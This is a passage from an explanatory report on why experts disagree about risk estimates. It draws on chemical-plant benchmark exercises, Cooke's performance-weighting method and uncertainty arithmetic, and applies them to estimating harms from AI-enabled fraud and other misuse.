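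Experts also tend to underestimate how much other experts will disagree with them. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. Readers can therefore infer little from one team's error range about what a second team would find.

### Six causes of disagreement about AI

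Researchers have documented some of the likely causes of disagreement for AI, but others are inferences from how people behave in other fields.

| Cause | Evidence from AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios under one label | Some members of the Delphi panel added up years of losses from scams, while at least one pictured a single attack | Documented, but its share of the spread is unknown |
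| Different baselines | Developers compare new models with human performance, older models or competitors' models | Documented for developers, mostly inferred for expert panels |
| Unequal access to data | METR saw internal Anthropic data that other outsiders can't see | Unequal access is documented, its effect on estimates is inferred |
| Different values | Experts disagreed about whether mass job losses are a catastrophe if society flourishes | Documented |
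| Selection of experts | Two human panels on malware differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points | The difference is documented, selection as its cause is inferred |
| Employers' interests | Some Delphi panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI | Inferred |

Experts who read a definition the same way can still have different scenarios in mind. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts in their Delphi study may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm.

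Equal access to information would probably help, but the ammonia teams had the same documents and still disagreed. Lauridsen and colleagues blame some of the teams' differences on limited contact with the plant's staff, which left the teams to work out for themselves how long a pipe was or how often it was in use. Pasman and Rogers add that companies are reluctant to share data on equipment failures for fear of publicity and legal consequences. AI companies have similar reasons to withhold data. On a panel, an official who has read classified reports about a terrorist group can give an estimate but can't explain it, so discussion can't resolve the disagreement.

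The clearest evidence on how employers' interests affect expert judgment comes from process safety. Italy has used a "threshold of credibility" of 1 in 10 million a year, and Maggi and colleagues say that this tempts analysts to estimate the likelihood of severe accidents as below the threshold. In audits, they found analyses that used faulty logic or unsuitable failure rates to dismiss types of accident that had already happened. Developers whose AI models are close to a capability threshold face a similar temptation.

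It is harder to show that employers have influenced estimates of AI risk. The Delphi panel's answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please an employer but also makes any influence harder to detect. Even if researchers found that AI companies' employees gave lower estimates than other experts, the cause could be selection rather than pressure, since people who consider AI very dangerous may be less willing to work there.

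### How modest differences multiply

The expected-harm formula for misuse multiplies four estimates, so their errors multiply too. Suppose each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, at one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the central estimate is 100 actors, there is roughly a 68% chance that the true number is between 33 and 300.

If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the total is not uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. On a logarithmic scale the variances add up, which gives:

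uncertainty factor = exp(√(4 × (ln 3)²)) = exp(2 ln 3) = 9

With a central estimate of $10 million a year, the 68% range therefore runs from $1.1 million to $90 million, and the 95% range from about $135,000 to $740 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is about 11 times the median. Two reports based on identical answers could then give headline figures of $10 million and $112 million, because one used the median and the other the mean.

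The errors are often not independent. An expert who overestimates how much AI helps criminals will probably overestimate the number of actors, their attempts and their success rate together. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty factor becomes:

3^√(4 + 12ρ)

A correlation of 0.25 raises the factor from 9 to about 18, a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 32, and a perfect correlation among all four errors raises it to 81. Negative correlations lower it. For example, if AI attracts more criminals than the expert expects but the newcomers are less skilled, the two errors partly offset.

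Shared assumptions can make experts seem to agree more than the evidence justifies. Suppose the organisers give everyone the same figures for two of the four factors, and nobody questions them. The experts now differ on only two factors, so the spread between their totals falls from a factor of 9 to about 4.7. But the supplied figures are as uncertain as before, so the true uncertainty is still a factor of 9. The ammonia teams' close agreement on the 10-inch pipe has the same limitation, because it applies to the 10-metre length the coordinators chose. Assessors of a real site could all agree on a wrong result if they used the wrong length.

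By the same arithmetic, even a perfect trial that removed all uncertainty about the probability of success would reduce the uncertainty in the total only from a factor of 9 to about 6.7.

### Asking a more precise question

The recalculation at the ammonia site is fairly good evidence that precise definitions reduce disagreement, at least when the original scenario leaves out important details. For AI, the question "How likely is catastrophic fraud?" leaves out the victims, the period, the method and the baseline. An assessor could instead ask how much money customers of British banks will lose in 2027 to criminals who use AI to write fake messages from a bank, beyond what those customers would lose if criminals had only the AI models of 2022.

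A precise question also covers much less. The assessor would need other questions for romance scams and false invoices, and experts who agree on each question might still disagree about what the list leaves out. Precise questions cannot settle differences in values either.

### Cooke's method

Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke developed a method for giving them more weight, which is known as the classical model and works as follows:

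1. The researchers write calibration questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The researchers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a median and a 90% range.
3. The researchers score each expert's statistical accuracy by checking how often the true answers fall inside the ranges and on either side of the medians. They also score how informative the ranges are, because anyone can be right with a range wide enough to include everything.
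4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off can get a weight of zero.
5. They use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

For example, suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer to only four of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only about once in 7,000 sets of ten questions, so this expert would get very little weight, however senior they were.

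Researchers disagree about how well performance weighting works. Early comparisons often used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours the weighted answer. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Clemen left out one question at a time, predicted it using weights set on the rest, and found no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. Cooke objected to leaving out questions one at a time. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the others. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 when they set and tested the weights on the same questions.

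This is reasonable evidence for the method, though one of the two researchers invented it. The advantage also came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted answers were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones, so someone who worries most about missing a disaster might still prefer equal weights.

For AI misuse, the main difficulty is finding suitable calibration questions. Researchers could ask cybersecurity experts how many ransomware attacks a forthcoming report will count, or how a new AI model will score on a hacking test. But an expert who does well on those questions may not be good at predicting what criminals will do with a much more capable AI system. For an AI-assisted epidemic, there are no similar events to ask about. In a small panel, such as the nine people in Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, the method could also give nearly all the weight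 to one or two experts. For now, calibration questions are probably more useful for showing experts that their ranges are too narrow than for weighting their judgments.

### Independent models and outside reviewers

Building several models of the same risk can show which conclusions depend on the choice of model. Agreement between the models means little unless they differ substantially. In ASSURANCE, all the models of how gas spreads had a similar structure and the same basic physics, so they could share errors. Two AI risk models that used the same expert panel and benchmarks would have this problem too, even if one traced the steps of an attack and the other was a Bayesian network.

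Models can still disagree after they have been tested against experiments. Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, cite a comparison of computer codes that model the sudden release of heavy gases. Earlier work had validated the codes against experiments, yet their predictions still differed by a factor of 3 to 5. That is much smaller than a factor of 100,000, but there are no comparable experiments for most of what AI risk models predict.

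A regulator could remove the spread in risk estimates by making everyone use one model. The Netherlands did this for chemical sites, prescribing one program and specifying its version and settings. Pasman and Fabiano call this "scientifically unsatisfactory" because it reduces the analyst's influence without making the answer more realistic, and it may discourage people from improving the model. The rule treats companies more equally, which is a benefit in licensing, but consistent results would be poor evidence that the estimated risks were correct.

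Outside review has a different weakness, because reviewers also have to use judgement. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a third Joint Research Centre exercise, which aimed to find out how far reviews of one study might differ and how this would affect the estimated risk. Teams from national authorities independently reviewed the same existing analysis of a Hungarian site that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol.

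AI regulators could copy this design by sending the same risk report to several reviewers who can't consult each other. They could also plant a few errors, as Murray and colleagues did with their single reviewer, and count how many each reviewer finds. Until someone does this, one favourable review is limited evidence, because a second reviewer might have objected.

Asking reviewers to put a number on their confidence may not help much. Pasman and Rogers report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found an example for each in which the result was implausible.

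### The case for preserving disagreement

Saeri and colleagues distinguish genuine disagreement from artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or haven't thought a question through. Discussion and clearer questions should reduce artificial disagreement. Genuine disagreement is worth keeping because it can show where knowledge is missing, as it did with ammonia on water. In that case, a facilitator who pressed everyone to accept a middle figure would have hidden the gap.

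A team whose estimate is an outlier may also have noticed a hazard that the others missed. For the break at the truck unloading arm, five teams' recalculated estimates were within a factor of 40 of each other. The sixth team's estimate was far higher, at about once in 480 years. That team had considered four causes: mechanical rupture of the arm, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a faulty connection. It found data only for mechanical rupture and had to guess the rest, and its result depended mostly on those guesses. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may well be, but a team that relied only on the available data would leave out accidents such as a driver pulling away too soon. Removing the outlier would make the results look much more consistent, but it might also remove the best description of the danger.

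The argument against preserving disagreement is mainly practical. Pasman and Fabiano observe that conflicting results give lawyers plenty to argue about and can lead authorities to delay decisions. A company could also pick the lowest figure in a published range and cite it as an expert's opinion. But a single number is also open to abuse, because it can make a political choice look like a technical one.

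It therefore makes sense to check whether a disagreement affects the decision. All the ammonia teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found that it exceeded the tolerable limit. The hundredfold difference between their estimates didn't change that conclusion, although the coordinators had deliberately invented a very dense population.

In a hypothetical case, five experts estimate the annual losses from a type of AI-enabled fraud at $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $80 million and $300 million. A safeguard would halve the losses. If it costs $500,000 a year, it is worth buying on every expert's estimate, so there is no need to argue further about the figures. If it costs $20 million a year, it is worth buying on only two experts' estimates. At that price, the mean estimate of about $79 million would justify the safeguard, but the median of $10 million would not.

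A company that saw only the mean would buy the safeguard without knowing that most of the panel's estimates were too low to justify it. If it saw all five estimates, it could ask the two experts with high ones how they reached them. They might have counted a kind of victim that the others left out, in which case the company should correct the question and ask again. Or they might expect criminals to adopt AI much faster than the others do, and the company could look for evidence on that before it decides.
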